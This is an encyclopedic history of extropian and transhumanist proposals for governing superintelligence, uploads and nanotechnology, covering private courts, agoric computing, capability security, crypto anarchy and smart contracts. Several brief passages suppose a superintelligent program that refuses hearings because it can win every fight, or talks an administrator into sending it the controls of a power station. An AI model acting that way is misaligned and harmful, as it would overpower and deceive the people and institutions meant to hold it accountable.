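# Extropian and transhumanist proposals for governing superintelligence and other post-human technology

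## Who the extropians were and what they wanted to govern

Extropianism was a transhumanist movement whose members held that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. It took shape in southern California in 1988 around a small magazine and spread in the 1990s through a busy mailing list. The extropians expected machines smarter than any human, human minds running on computers, and microscopic devices that could build copies of themselves. Most of them also wanted little or no government, so they had to explain what besides the state would stop one of these new powers from conquering or destroying everyone else. Between 1988 and the middle of the 2000s, they and their critics proposed competing private courts, contracts enforced by software, police made of tiny machines, and a single benevolent AI that would prevent violence throughout the Solar System.

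### The magazine, the institute and the lists

Max More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. According to a cover story in The Observer (1995), while there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes its clients after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom W. Bell, later a law professor, who signed his extropian articles "T.O. Morrow". Together they edited *Extropy*, whose title More used as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) dates the first issue to August/September 1988 and puts its print run at 50 copies.

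According to Goertzel, the magazine later had several thousand subscribers. Reboil's index of *Extropy* lists 17 issues up to 1996. Neural's *Extropy n.2* reproduces the contents page of a 1993 issue, which includes an article on electronic cash, another on "nanocomputers", an essay entitled "Pigs in cyberspace" and an interview with a software designer. Goertzel dates the magazine's move to the web to 1997. In *EXTROPY ONLINE now open for reading*, More told readers that the web edition would add material regularly rather than appear in separate issues.

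More (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, and the programmer Hal Finney both recalled that the Extropians mailing list, where most of the later debates took place, began in August 1991. By August 1992 More was signing documents as executive director of the Extropy Institute, which ran the list and, from 1994, a series of conferences. The institute's board closed it in 2006. The sociologist James Hughes notes in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that most people who considered themselves extropians never met another, and that small groups gathered in California, Washington and Boston.

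The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 for transhumanists of all political views. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky started SL4, a mailing list for people who already took superintelligence seriously and wanted to argue about its consequences.

Besides More and Morrow, these are the people whose proposals come up most often:

- Tim May helped to found the cypherpunks, a circle of programmers who promoted encryption as a political weapon.
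- Hal Finney, also a cypherpunk, wrote the magazine's 1993 article on electronic cash.
- Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, developed the idea of the smart contract.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, designed betting markets for settling disputed questions, and later a form of government that would use them.
- K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, brought molecular nanotechnology to a general readership in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.
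- Mark S. Miller, the software designer in the 1993 interview, worked on the hypertext project Xanadu and on markets for computing resources.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected intelligent robots to succeed humanity.
- Nick Bostrom asked whether the world would end up under one highest authority.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, devised the Sysop Scenario, in which one benevolent AI blocks coercion everywhere.

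### What survives of the debates

Nobody can read the first five years of the list in full. Subscribers could join free for 30 days and then had to pay an annual fee, which Goertzel declined to do. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a long-standing member, wrote that the list had once admitted only paying members, that its rules forbade copying posts to outsiders, and that no one had archived the early days. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in mock fury that people mourned the Library of Alexandria while this loss was happening in their own backyard.

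In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a history of ideas about AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser gives a different reason for the gap: subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions private, so publishing them would require everyone's permission. Both accounts can be true if members kept their own copies. At least one member evidently did, because in August 1996 Finney described messages from the list's first weeks, and More urged him to post them.

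The public record of the extropians mailing list goes back to at least 1996, not 1998 as Muehlhauser has it. More (1996) mentioned that messages were now appearing on the archive when he reposted the movement's creed in *The Extropian Principles* on 25 July 1996, and a reader of Muehlhauser's article found posts from 1996 and 1997 there. Some earlier material survives because people copied it elsewhere, such as the list statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to the cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*. From 1996 on, the record is hard to use because it is so large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the old archive at about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors. A participant who comments there says that the successor list, extropy-chat, picks up about a year and a half after the old archive stops.

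The magazine is the main evidence for the years before 1996, and a LessWrong user, Deku-shrub, had recovered most of its early issues by 2017. Claims that somebody had an idea "on the list" in, say, 1992 usually rest on memory. The magazine's articles are also finished statements that their writers chose to publish, whereas a list post may be a joke, a provocation or an idea that its writer soon abandoned.

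### The technologies at issue

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Uploading was one of the ways the extropians imagined creating one. It involves scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate its network of neurons on a computer. If the method works, the simulation thinks and remembers as the original person did. Because an upload would be software, its owner could run it faster on faster hardware or copy it like any other file. Such copying would upset political arrangements that depend on counting people.

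Another was a program that improves itself. Goertzel reports that Yudkowsky called this "seed AI". Programmers write a moderately intelligent system that can modify its own code, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. If this process runs quickly, the builders of the first such program, or the program itself, might gain an enormous lead over everyone else.

Writers on the list used "Singularity" in two senses. In More's 1996 principles, it means a time when life changes so fast and so radically that nobody can foresee what lies beyond. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky used it to mean the point at which artificial intelligence first exceeds human intelligence. This second sense refers to a particular event, which people could try to bring about, delay or steer.

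Molecular nanotechnology would build things by placing molecules one at a time. To make anything large this way, engineers would need vast numbers of tiny builders, and the obvious way to get them is to have the builders copy themselves. A device that copied itself once an hour would number more than sixteen million after a day. "Gray goo" is the nickname for an accident or attack in which such devices keep copying themselves out of whatever material they find, including living things. A single release would be enough to cause this, and a court hearing a week later would come too late to stop it.

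### Three ways to want less government

On the list, "libertarian" covered at least three positions. Defenders of a minimal state want a government that runs only police, courts and defence. Anarcho-capitalists want no state, and would have people buy protection and dispute resolution from competing firms. Crypto anarchists expect encryption and digital cash to put people's dealings beyond the reach of states, whatever voters prefer.

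More defined libertarianism strictly. *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (Hollick, 1997) quotes him doubting that any view that allows taxation counts as libertarian, and observing that even minimal statists such as the novelist Ayn Rand looked for ways to fund their state through lotteries and fees. More's own early writing leans towards anarcho-capitalism, and Morrow's does so openly. In 1991 Morrow published an essay on privately produced law that drew on the economist David Friedman, whose book *The Machinery of Freedom* More put on the movement's reading list. According to a list post of June 1997, Friedman makes an economic argument that protection firms' incentives would push them towards a largely, though not perfectly, libertarian result. Morrow also hoped for a place to put these ideas into practice. The abstract of his article "Extropia", reproduced in a post of September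 1998, calls on extropians to start building a community of their own.

In November 1993 Greg Downing, who had been reading the list for some time, remarked that everyone seemed to agree that government intervention was undesirable, and asked what extropians should do about it. Tim May, the crypto anarchist, replied in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1993) that some extropians believed strong cryptography would make state power decline, "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly".

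Some extropians were certainly minimal statists, but they are harder to name. A June 2004 post describes extropians who favoured a government that maintained the market's legal order and did little else. It also describes some who would accept public funding of basic science or some regulation, and others who liked private communities with something close to a government, as long as everyone consented when they joined.

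### From "spontaneous order" to "open society"

Max More set out the movement's values in a document that he revised for over a decade, and its political clause changed more than any other. Finney recalled that the 1991 text included a principle called "Cooperative Diversity". Version 2.01, from August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation reprints, has "Spontaneous Order" instead. The term means order that arises from many people's separate actions without anyone designing it, as market prices do.

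More explained the principle in version 2.6, of January 1996. He wrote that society was leaving behind democracy, as well as tribal, feudal and authoritarian rule, and moving towards "a polycentric system of distributed power" among independent agents, whose plans the market would coordinate. His main argument was that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no group of experts can run an economy well from the centre.

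Two days after More posted that version, Goertzel (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, asked why the state did not count as a spontaneous order too, since it had emerged without anyone imposing it from outside. He added that free markets tend to drift into monopoly, citing Microsoft. More replied the same day, disputing that Microsoft's success was to everyone's detriment. When Finney raised the point about the state again in August, More answered more fully that governments result from a kind of spontaneous order but are not examples of one, because spontaneous processes can produce results that are hostile to spontaneous order. This answer preserves his definition but somewhat weakens his political position. If unplanned competition can end in a state, it might also end with one machine in charge, and anyone who relies on competition to prevent this needs a further argument.

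In 1998 More rewrote the clause. His first draft of version 3.0, on 4 September, expanded the principles from five to seven. After a month of criticism, More told the list on 11 October that he still thought markets were usually the best way to organise things, but no longer wanted to make them essential. He said a moneyless system of allocation would be perfectly compatible with the principles if someone could make it work, but a "Stalinist transhumanism" would not be. Ten days later he announced that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order".

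In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), More treats law and government as means to happiness and progress, and favours whichever laws best keep a society open at a given time. He opposes "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", wants lawmakers and enforcers to live under their own rules, and would let people join strict or hierarchical communities as long as they can leave. This version omits the earlier remark about evolving away from democracy.

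Some members disliked the change. One complained in August 1999 that he had joined when the list had an "explicit anarcho-capitalist bias", and called the revision a "wimp-out". Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Transhuman List Blatant Commentary*, answered that extropians had to balance the desire for freedom against the risks of very open societies if they wanted to get nanotechnology and survive the Singularity. In October 2000, *v2.5 vs v3.0* still lamented the loss of the old slogans.

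Goertzel's essay of September 2000 suggests that the new wording had changed the movement's politics little. He calls extropianism "libertarian transhumanism" and reports that the vast majority of its adherents wanted to abolish government totally or almost totally. He objected more to the movement's lack of compassion. He cites a 1993 interview in which Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that it does not matter what people do, since they will be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. He also recalls his friend Sasha Chislenko, an extropian programmer who had fled the Soviet Union, saying, only half joking, that people should have to pay for air and that those who could not should suffocate. Goertzel feared that despots in the far future might quote such remarks as an excuse, and called for a "humanist transhumanism".

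This is thin evidence about the membership. Goertzel concedes that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, that Chislenko was unfailingly kind in practice, and that the movement had no orthodoxy. But some years earlier he had put the question to the list directly by proposing compassion as an ethical universal. He got some hostile replies and a few refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, and then the members returned to their previous subject. Hughes, an officer of the rival World Transhumanist Association, took a similar position in *The Politics of Transhumanism* in January 2002, urging transhumanists to distance themselves from their "anarcho-capitalist roots". More objected that much of the essay was "slanted for obvious purposes", and Hughes did have an interest in promoting his own organisation.

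### What keeps the peace among unequals

All three libertarian positions shared a difficulty that mattered more than the quarrels over the label. Each relies on a rough balance of strength to keep the peace. A minimal state can protect its citizens because no citizen is stronger than the police. Protection firms have reason to settle their disputes when each would lose more than it gained by fighting. Encryption protects a person who holds a secret key as long as no one can break the cipher or take the key by force. A superintelligent program, an upload with a million copies or the first owner of self-replicating weapons might be stronger than everyone else combined, and would then have little need to bargain.

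More's case against central planning has the same weakness. In 1996 he wrote that no group of experts can understand and control the complexity of an economy and society. In 1998 he specified a society "composed of other individuals like themselves". Whether or not he had superintelligence in mind, this version is more accurate, and it leaves open what a planner very different from the people it governed could do. An extropian who accepted that such a planner was possible could try to stop anyone from gaining that much power, or try to ensure that whoever gained it first was benevolent. Stopping everyone would require a guard strong enough to restrain the most powerful agents, which would itself be a dangerous concentration of coercive power. Relying on a benevolent planner would give one agent complete control that nobody else could take back.

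## Law without a state, 1988 to 1996

The extropians first argued that nobody needed to hold the highest power. In the first issues of *Extropy*, Max More argued that the state is a habit of mind and that complex societies organise themselves. Tom Bell described how private firms could supply law. Both wrote mainly about human beings, who roughly have the balance of strength that such arrangements require.

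### The state as a habit of obedience

More published "Deep Anarchy" as Max O'Connor. A reader who wrote to More in 1997 placed it in issue 5, from the winter of 1990, while More's own glossary (2001) dates the idea to 1989. *Deep Anarchy List Created* (Mann, 2000) quotes the opening, which ridicules anarchists who join a political party in the hope of abolishing the state. More thought these anarchists were wrong to treat "the State" as an entity of any kind, concrete or abstract, and concluded that "we already live in an anarchy".

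One of More's two arguments started from methodological individualism, the rule that social scientists should explain events by what individual people do. On this rule, taxation consists of a clerk who sends a demand, a taxpayer who pays it, and police officers who would come if she did not. No further agent does the taxing. More called his other argument "the argument from fuzziness". It presumably relied on the state having no clear boundary. For example, a builder with a contract for a prison is not clearly inside or outside the state. In his glossary, More draws the practical conclusion that people can abolish states only by changing beliefs and behaviour.

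In *Pemes*, Frederick Mann, posting as Freespeak (1998), went further and claimed that governments lose their power over anyone who gives up the beliefs that support them. Nico Myowna objected that the government keeps its power over the dissenter because everyone else still obeys. Another participant thought a core of dissenters would be enough to undo that power. Mann answered that officials got almost nothing out of him, though he also guessed that there were only about a dozen Deep Anarchists in the world. Myowna's argument is stronger, because each person obeys partly because he expects others to. Even if More's thesis is right about what states are made of, it doesn't give a single person a way to escape their power.

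### Order that nobody designs

A year or so later, More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, asked what would hold a society together instead. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he contrasted spontaneous order with constructed order, such as a car or a company's legal structure, which somebody designs for a purpose. Markets, languages and ecosystems are spontaneous orders. Such an order arises when its elements follow suitable rules, and it has no purpose of its own, although people can pursue many different purposes within it. He thought people overlook spontaneous orders because these are too complex and abstract to see without a theory. He compared socialists to believers in a creator, since both assume a complicated pattern must have had a planner.

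The essay also explains why More thought planners could never know as much as prices convey. Much of what a good producer knows is tacit. She could not explain it to an official, but it affects what she charges. Economic statistics arrive late and need revision, and by then the economy has changed. More insisted that planners would fail however much computing power they had, and he wanted to apply the same lesson inside computers. He described Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's idea of "agoric" systems, in which programs own their data and bid against one another for memory and disk space. He expected future artificial minds to need something similar to coordinate their parts.

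A spontaneous order still needs rules, and More's were self-ownership and private property, with thieves and fraudsters paying restitution to their victims. He declined to say whether enforcing these rules required a state, and referred readers to Bell and David Friedman for the argument that it did not. Without that argument, the essay shows only that a market can do without a planner, and the market may still need a state to enforce its rules.

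In 1996, members of the list argued over whether governments are spontaneous orders. More doubted that the brutality, false beliefs and random circumstances behind governments amounted to a spontaneously ordering process. Peter McCluskey did not see why false beliefs or random circumstances should disqualify a process. More gave the example of corporations, which people design although a market produces them. He also said that not every spontaneous order is good by extropian standards, and that for well over a year he had been thinking of dropping the principle, partly because its name might suggest that they all are. He said markets might not produce the best result, but he knew of no other system that produced better ones.

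### Courts and police for hire

In Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, people hire protection agencies much as they buy insurance. When clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies agree on an arbitrator because fighting is expensive. They usually do this in advance because they expect more disputes. Courts compete for this business by being fair and quick. Friedman expected this system to produce largely libertarian law because people would pay more to be left alone than others would pay to push them around.

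Bell (1991) brought these ideas to *Extropy* in *Privately Produced Law*, which he published under his own name instead of "Morrow". He made the anarcho-capitalist case but declined the label in a note. He argued that a state's power comes more from its law than from its army or police, since soldiers and officers only follow orders, and that a state could hire out its police and remain a state. He wanted consumers to choose the law. Bell (1995) later said he preferred to call such a system "polycentric", meaning that overlapping authorities compete freely.

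Bell's version relies on legal insurers. Most contracts would name an arbitrator. If a contract did not, and one party refused to go to court, the other would claim compensation from her insurer, which would acquire her right to restitution and arrange a hearing with the other side's insurer. A client who lost or refused to cooperate would face higher premiums or lose his insurance, and a credit bureau run by the industry would warn other insurers about him.

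People would avoid dealing with anyone who had no insurance. If an uninsured person committed a wrong, the victim's insurer could pursue him or sell the claim to a private police agency or bounty hunter. Whoever caught him would want money, since punishment brings no profit. They might garnish his wages or, in the worst case, hold him in a workhouse until he had paid. The parties would have to agree on a court and the body of law it applied, and Bell expected this to push most courts towards one basic code.

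In an invented example, Ana says that Ben wrecked her workshop and owes her $10,000, and Ben denies it. Ana's agency pays her and takes over the claim. Ben's agency has promised to cover whatever he owes. A hearing would cost each agency $500 and a fight would cost each $20,000. Both agencies think each side would have an even chance of winning, whether at a hearing or in a fight.

| Expected result | Hearing | Fight |
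|---|---|---|
| Ana's agency | +$4,500 | −$15,000 |
| Ben's agency | −$5,500 | −$25,000 |

Each agency is $19,500 better off at the hearing. Even an agency that was certain to win a fight should refuse it, because certainty would add only $5,000 to its expected result. In general, an agency gains by fighting only if

A party expects to do better by fighting than by going to a hearing when (chance of winning the fight − chance of winning the hearing) × amount at stake > cost of the fight − cost of the hearing.

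So the agencies go to an arbitrator. If Ben loses, his agency pays the $10,000 and raises his premium.

### Bell's evidence and its limits

Bell had two kinds of evidence that such a system could work. One was modern arbitration. He counted about 600 arbitration associations in the United States, which together took some 90,000 cases in 1989. The largest, the American Arbitration Association, had 52,520 filings that year, over 36% more than in 1980. Bell (1999) added in *The feasibility of privately produced law* that one private firm handled about 15,000 arbitrations and mediations in 1997. These figures show that businesses often prefer private judges, but not that private judges can manage without public ones. Bell reports that the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner argued that private adjudication depends on state courts to back up its decisions. He thought the economist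 Bruce Benson had answered them with cases such as the law merchant, the customary law that medieval traders developed.

His other evidence came from societies that had law before they had a strong state. In Anglo-Saxon England, groups of ten to twelve people guaranteed one another's behaviour and paid the fines of any member who broke the law. Nobody would deal with a person who could not find a group, so expulsion was a severe penalty. Public assemblies called moots heard disputes but usually had no power to compel anyone to attend or obey. Killers owed compensation to the victim's family and risked outlawry and feud if they did not pay.

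Bell's account of how this system ended is awkward for his theory. Weak victims could not make strong offenders come to court, so kings offered to champion them and charged the offender an extra fee, which made enforcing the law profitable. In the ninth century King Alfred claimed a fee for every assault in his kingdom, although he was too weak to collect it. Over the following centuries kings grew stronger, used taxes to undercut rival courts, and overruled them by force. Bell observes that Henry II settled his dispute with the Church over jurisdiction by having Archbishop Thomas Becket killed. Competing law gave way to a monopoly because some parties were much stronger than others, first the offenders and then the kings.

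Bell tried to explain why a future dictator would do worse. A firm that spent money on war would have to charge more or offer less, and its customers would leave. If it taxed them to prevent this, it would have become a state, and Bell did not think a state's faults could count against private law. He also argued that power in such a society would be too dispersed to seize, since there would be no capital city to capture and every act of coercion would anger some protection agency. The tyrant's servants should hesitate to follow orders, because the agencies would hold them liable too. He admitted that no one could guarantee success, which would depend on a critical mass of people believing that they should be free to choose their own law.

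The agencies might also collude, and Robin Hanson thought that large-scale collusion could end in war and tyranny. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, he proposed a compromise in which private firms would supply enforcement, courts and the choice of law, while a central government would use antitrust rules to stop them colluding. He thought the same government would be a natural provider of defence against invasion. This addresses a gap in Bell's argument, but it restores an authority that must be stronger than the firms it regulates.

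Private law might not turn out libertarian either. In July 1997, Hal Finney reminded the list that it had discussed the system approvingly several times, and that some libertarian principles could become prohibitively expensive if a large majority despised them. A devout majority, for example, might charge heavily to tolerate conduct that offended it. Friedman's prediction depends on an estimate of what people will pay for, which could be wrong for a particular society.

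### The list as a small experiment

The extropians tried some of this themselves. Their mailing list had private rules and a procedure for adjudicating disputes, and members debated competing legal codes for it. Readers could use software to screen out unwanted messages, and members could trade in one another's reputations on a market called the Hawthorne Exchange. More had anticipated both tools in his 1991 essay. He described hypertext readers who would filter out writers of doubtful reputation, and he recommended Hanson's plan for betting on disputed scientific claims because careless opinions would then cost money.

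The *Cyphernomicon*, a long set of notes on the cypherpunks and their ideas, describes the competing codes as an experiment that did not succeed very well, "for various reasons". It is harder to establish what became of the adjudication, the filters and the exchange, because they date from years for which no public archive of the list survives.

Even a success would have proved little, because members could not hit one another or seize one another's goods, and the worst penalty was losing access to a discussion. The Extropy Institute ran the list, so there was still a final authority. The same notes describe the cypherpunks' list as an example of private law, but they also mention the constraints of its host machine and include the question of whether the list operated under United States law, given its members in dozens of countries. House rules set by an owner are a familiar kind of private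 law, but Bell needed courts that did not depend on an owner's authority.

The economist Dani Rodrik later objected that self-enforcing agreements do not scale. In Cato Unbound's *Polycentric Governance* (2007), Benson replied that communities with customary law rely on more than conscience and tit-for-tat, and often bring in third parties. That may answer Rodrik for large numbers of people of ordinary strength, but it is less helpful for a community with one member whom no third party can restrain.

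### One party that can win every fight

Suppose Ben is a superintelligence who is certain to beat Ana's agency in a fight, at a cost of $100. A hearing would cost him $5,500 on average, so he saves $5,400 by refusing to attend. The right-hand side of the inequality above is now negative, so he would fight even if he were certain to win the hearing. Ana's agency could ask the others for help, as Bell expected, but this is useful only if together they are stronger than Ben.

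More's essay contains a reply, though he wrote it about people who live a very long time. He drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had held a computer tournament for strategies in a repeated game where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Cheating scores higher in any single round, but both players do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. The strategy called Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, did consistently well. Axelrod concluded that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. More reasoned that people who live for centuries would expect to meet again indefinitely, and that computer networks would let anyone look up whether someone had cheated before. He expected boycotts to become a serious threat and long-lived people to be more careful about violence.

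This is a good argument as long as the stronger party wants to trade. If a boycott costs Ben $1,000 a year, it wipes out his $5,400 gain in the sixth year, so he will go to the hearing if he is patient. But if he can make everything he needs, the boycott costs him nothing, however long he lives. Tit-for-Tat also assumes that the victim can retaliate, which is impossible for someone Ben has killed or disarmed.

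More's claim that computing power cannot make central planning work offers another possible reply. A superintelligence would still lack the tacit knowledge of billions of people, and if its own mind worked like a market, it might not act as a single planner. But conquering a society does not require the ability to run its economy well. More had also pointed out that a market can contain corporations, which plan internally and act as one towards outsiders. A mind whose parts bid against one another for memory might also act as one.

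He also expected people to spread out into space habitats, where communities could live by their own rules. Moving away protects a community from a neighbour with limited reach, but it only delays a faster and better-equipped pursuer.

### A party that can copy itself

Private law depends on establishing who owes what to whom, and uploads would make this difficult. Suppose an upload borrows money, makes a copy, gives the copy the money and deletes itself. The copy remembers taking out the loan but may say that another person signed for it. Debtors can escape this way if courts treat copies as separate people. But if courts treat them as one person, an honest copy may be sent to the workhouse for a fraud that another copy committed long after the two diverged.

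More had already dealt with an easier case in July 1991, when he introduced "virtual rights" for partials. In science fiction, a partial is a simulation of part of someone's personality that carries out a limited task. The rights belong to the person whose partial it is, and More compared them to those of a corporation. This works for an assistant with a clear owner, but a complete copy has as good a claim as the original to be the owner.

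The Anglo-Saxon surety group suggests a better rule, although Bell did not apply it to uploads. All copies of one original could pledge to pay one another's fines, and outsiders could refuse to deal with any copy that had not pledged. The original would then have a reason to be careful about making copies. But an Anglo-Saxon feared expulsion because he needed his neighbours, whereas a group of a million copies could supply most of its own labour and company, and might be the largest customer of every protection agency in the region. Finney warned that a majority could make other people's freedom too expensive, and one mind, copied often enough, could become that majority. Bell's critical mass of believers would not be a safeguard either if someone could create the believers by copying.

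### Would government become obsolete?

In December 1998 Donaghe (1998), an anarcho-capitalist, told the list that he was sick of defending capitalism and that mature nanotechnology would settle the argument. If machines provided food, clothing and shelter almost for free, people would have no use for a government. They might also stop using money, which would leave the government with nothing to tax. The government also could not extort anything from people protected by "utility fog", a swarm of tiny robots that would shield them from almost any physical harm, "except maybe huge explosions". He asked what supporters of government would do when it became obsolete.

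Donaghe's post is more a series of questions than a worked-out theory, but it does address inequality of force. If everyone had a perfect shield, better weapons would not matter, and private law could work among very unequal parties. That requires defence to stay ahead of attack for everyone at once. Donaghe himself makes an exception for large explosions, and an attacker who took over the fog's software would control the machines surrounding his victim. Some extropians had by then discussed automatic police made of such machines, which raises the question of who would write their instructions.

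Cheap machines also weaken More's and Bell's arguments. Bell expected a warlike firm to go bankrupt because its customers would refuse to pay for soldiers and weapons, but a firm whose weapons built themselves would need neither the customers nor their money. The liability he planned for a tyrant's servants would deter nobody if the servants were robots. "Deep Anarchy" has the same weakness, since people can bring down a government by disobeying it only if it needs their obedience.

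## Contracts and betting markets run by software, 1988 to 2000

Private courts can only make a wrongdoer pay after the event, so they are useless against someone no agency can defeat. Software can instead prevent a rule from being broken. A cash machine, for example, won't pay out more than a customer has in her account, however strong or rich she is. From 1988 several people in and around the extropian circle tried to extend this kind of rule to property, contracts and money. Robin Hanson wanted to use software for betting markets that would show which policies would work, so that a society would not have to rely on planners or experts.

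### Programs that own property

In their 1988 paper *Markets and Computation*, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler described computers in which programs buy and sell the resources they run on. These "agoric" systems, which More later described in *Extropy*, take their name from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting and market place. Whoever owns storage space or processor time charges programs for using it. Those programs pass the cost on to the programs they serve, perhaps adding a royalty for their author, and the human user pays the final bill. If the user also owns the machine, the money only circulates inside it, but the prices still show which activities cost more than they are worth.

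*Incentive Engineering* (1988), a companion paper, proposed auctioning processor time and letting programs negotiate over storage. A program would pay rent for its place in memory, and the system would evict anything that nobody paid to keep. Each program would decide what to store, so a central scheduler would not need any information about the results. Suppose a program has computed a result that would cost 2 cents to compute again, and other programs request it three times an hour. Keeping the result saves 6 cents an hour, so the program should store it only while the rent is below that amount.

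The market also deals with copying, which was a weak point of private law. Many operating systems give running programs equal turns on the processor, so four programs would each get a quarter of its time. But if one of them starts 96 copies of itself, it and its copies get 97% of the time. Under agoric rules each copy must pay for its turns, so a program gains nothing by multiplying unless the copies earn more than they cost. An upload that copied itself would also have to pay for its copies' processor time. This limits what idle copies can use, but profitable copies would still spread.

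Miller and Drexler had also seen a flaw in the idea that a network can expose cheats. Where new names are easy to get, a cheat can escape a blacklist by taking one. They relied instead on good records, which are safe as long as nobody can claim another's identity. A newcomer without a record could post a cash bond, but this requires a third party whom both sides trust to hold the money and judge the work.

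### Rights that a program cannot exceed

A market like this fails if programs can read their rivals' secrets or overwrite their money. Miller and Drexler proposed to prevent this with "capability security", under which a program can use only objects it holds a reference to. Program A can get access to program B in three ways: A's creator had access and built it in, another program with access sends it to A, or A creates B.

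On an ordinary personal computer, a word processor runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so an attacker who takes over the program can delete her photographs. Under capability security, she would give the word processor access to only one document. The program would have no way to refer to her photographs, so no command it issued could delete them. This would prevent the deletion without anyone having to detect the attack or catch the attacker.

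Miller generalised from this in "Computer Security as the Future of Law", a talk for the extropians' 1997 conference. He argued that human law forbids theft and then pursues thieves, whereas a computer system can exclude theft from the possible actions. He and Drexler had already written in 1988 that computers could turn rules into "genuine constraints", where a legal system can only penalise violations. Szabo's *Rights, Remedies, and Security Models* likewise describes computer security as an attempt to create a "self-enforcing subset of law".

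The 1988 paper acknowledges that a secure layer of software cannot make an insecure system secure. Security depends on what programs cannot do, and adding a layer does not remove any of the underlying system's abilities. Programs running beneath the layer can bypass it and destroy whatever is inside. Anyone with physical control of the machine has similar power, so Miller and Drexler wanted tamper-resistant hardware or, if necessary, computers locked in a vault.

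Capability security also lets access pass by consent, however a program obtained that consent. If a superintelligent program talked an administrator into sending it the controls of a power station, it would have broken no rule. Human law has doctrines of fraud and undue influence for such cases, but they require a judge who can tell that something improper happened.

Agoric computing has seen limited use, and everyday operating systems did not adopt it. The bibliography *Robot Markets* lists Spawn, a "distributed computational economy" of 1992 in which programs bid for time on idle workstations. Miller and Drexler had warned that for small enough transactions the bookkeeping would use more resources than it saved, and had expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

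Part of the scheme returned with blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015, charges a fee for each step a program takes, and the fee rises with demand. Miller became chief scientist of Agoric, a blockchain firm named after the old papers. According to an interview the firm published, his work on smart contracts had focused on secure agreements between two parties. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann later proposed decentralised ways to reduce the dangers of AI.

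### Hiding from the police

Capabilities protect programs when the machine's owner can be trusted, but Tim May wanted to protect people from owners and governments they did not trust. In a November 1992 message, May wrote that his "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" dated from mid-1988 and that he had read it at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks in September 1992.

In the manifesto, May predicts that two people will be able to talk, trade and sign contracts without either learning the other's legal name. The main tool is public-key encryption. Each person keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the owner can read. The owner can use the private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature.

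Encryption hides what a message contains but not who sent it to whom. To hide that too, the sender wraps the message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of relays. Each relay removes one layer, mixes the message with others and passes it on. The link between sender and recipient stays hidden as long as one relay is honest, although an eavesdropper who studies enough traffic may eventually guess it.

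May admitted that this technology would help thieves, spies and tax evaders, and that it would make possible "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion", but he thought states could not stop it. Assassination markets damage his position more than he admitted, because the customer and the killer can stay anonymous while the victim can probably still be found and killed. Bell's protection agencies deter murder by finding the murderer and making him pay, so a technology that hides murderers weakens private law at least as much as it weakens the state.

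### Contracts that carry themselves out

Nick Szabo looked for agreements that would need less enforcement of any kind. His *Smart Contracts* (1996), a partial rewrite of an article from *Extropy* 16, defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, together with the procedures the parties use to carry them out. Smart contracts in this sense involve no artificial intelligence. His model was the vending machine, which takes coins and dispenses a drink and the right change. It needs no clerk or police officer as long as the till holds less money than it would cost to break in.

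This is the same kind of comparison that kept the protection agencies from fighting. A rational thief won't spend $200 to defeat a lock that protects $50. The lock protects the machine only as long as breaking it costs more than the till holds. If someone invents a tool that opens the lock for $1, the contract built into the machine becomes worthless, even though its terms are the same.

Szabo called courts, police and video evidence "reactive" security because they are used after a breach. He called a lock "proactive" because it makes the breach harder to commit. Smart contracts were meant to rely on locks instead of courts as much as possible. In his main example, a bank finances someone's car. The car starts only for a driver with the right digital key, and if the borrower stops paying, control of the key returns to the bank. Szabo adds in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that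 the final payment should permanently switch off the bank's back door, since the contract no longer gives the bank any power over the car.

Even this simple contract needs exceptions. Szabo remarked that it would be rude to disable the car at 75 miles an hour on the freeway, and he also wanted an allowance for hardship. A car can easily measure its speed, but someone will have to judge whether the borrower has really lost her job.

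Szabo connected these ideas to private law. Firms that sold law and protection could hold digital liens over their customers' bank accounts and investments, and collect fines without sending anyone in person. This improves on Bell's plan, in which an insurer might have to hire a bounty hunter. But a lien covers only what the customer owns, and Szabo acknowledged that some dangers could cause damage far exceeding a customer's assets. He argued that a firm should not let its customers put others at risk in ways no insurer would cover, such as by building a nuclear plant without liability insurance. The same rule would forbid most of the technologies that worried the extropians.

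### An intermediary made of mathematics

Many contracts rely on a third party, such as an auctioneer who sees all the bids. In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) imagined the ideal third party as a deity who takes everyone's secret information, works out the answer and reveals nothing else. He reported that cryptographers had come close to this with "multiparty secure computation", which lets people calculate something together while keeping their own figures private.

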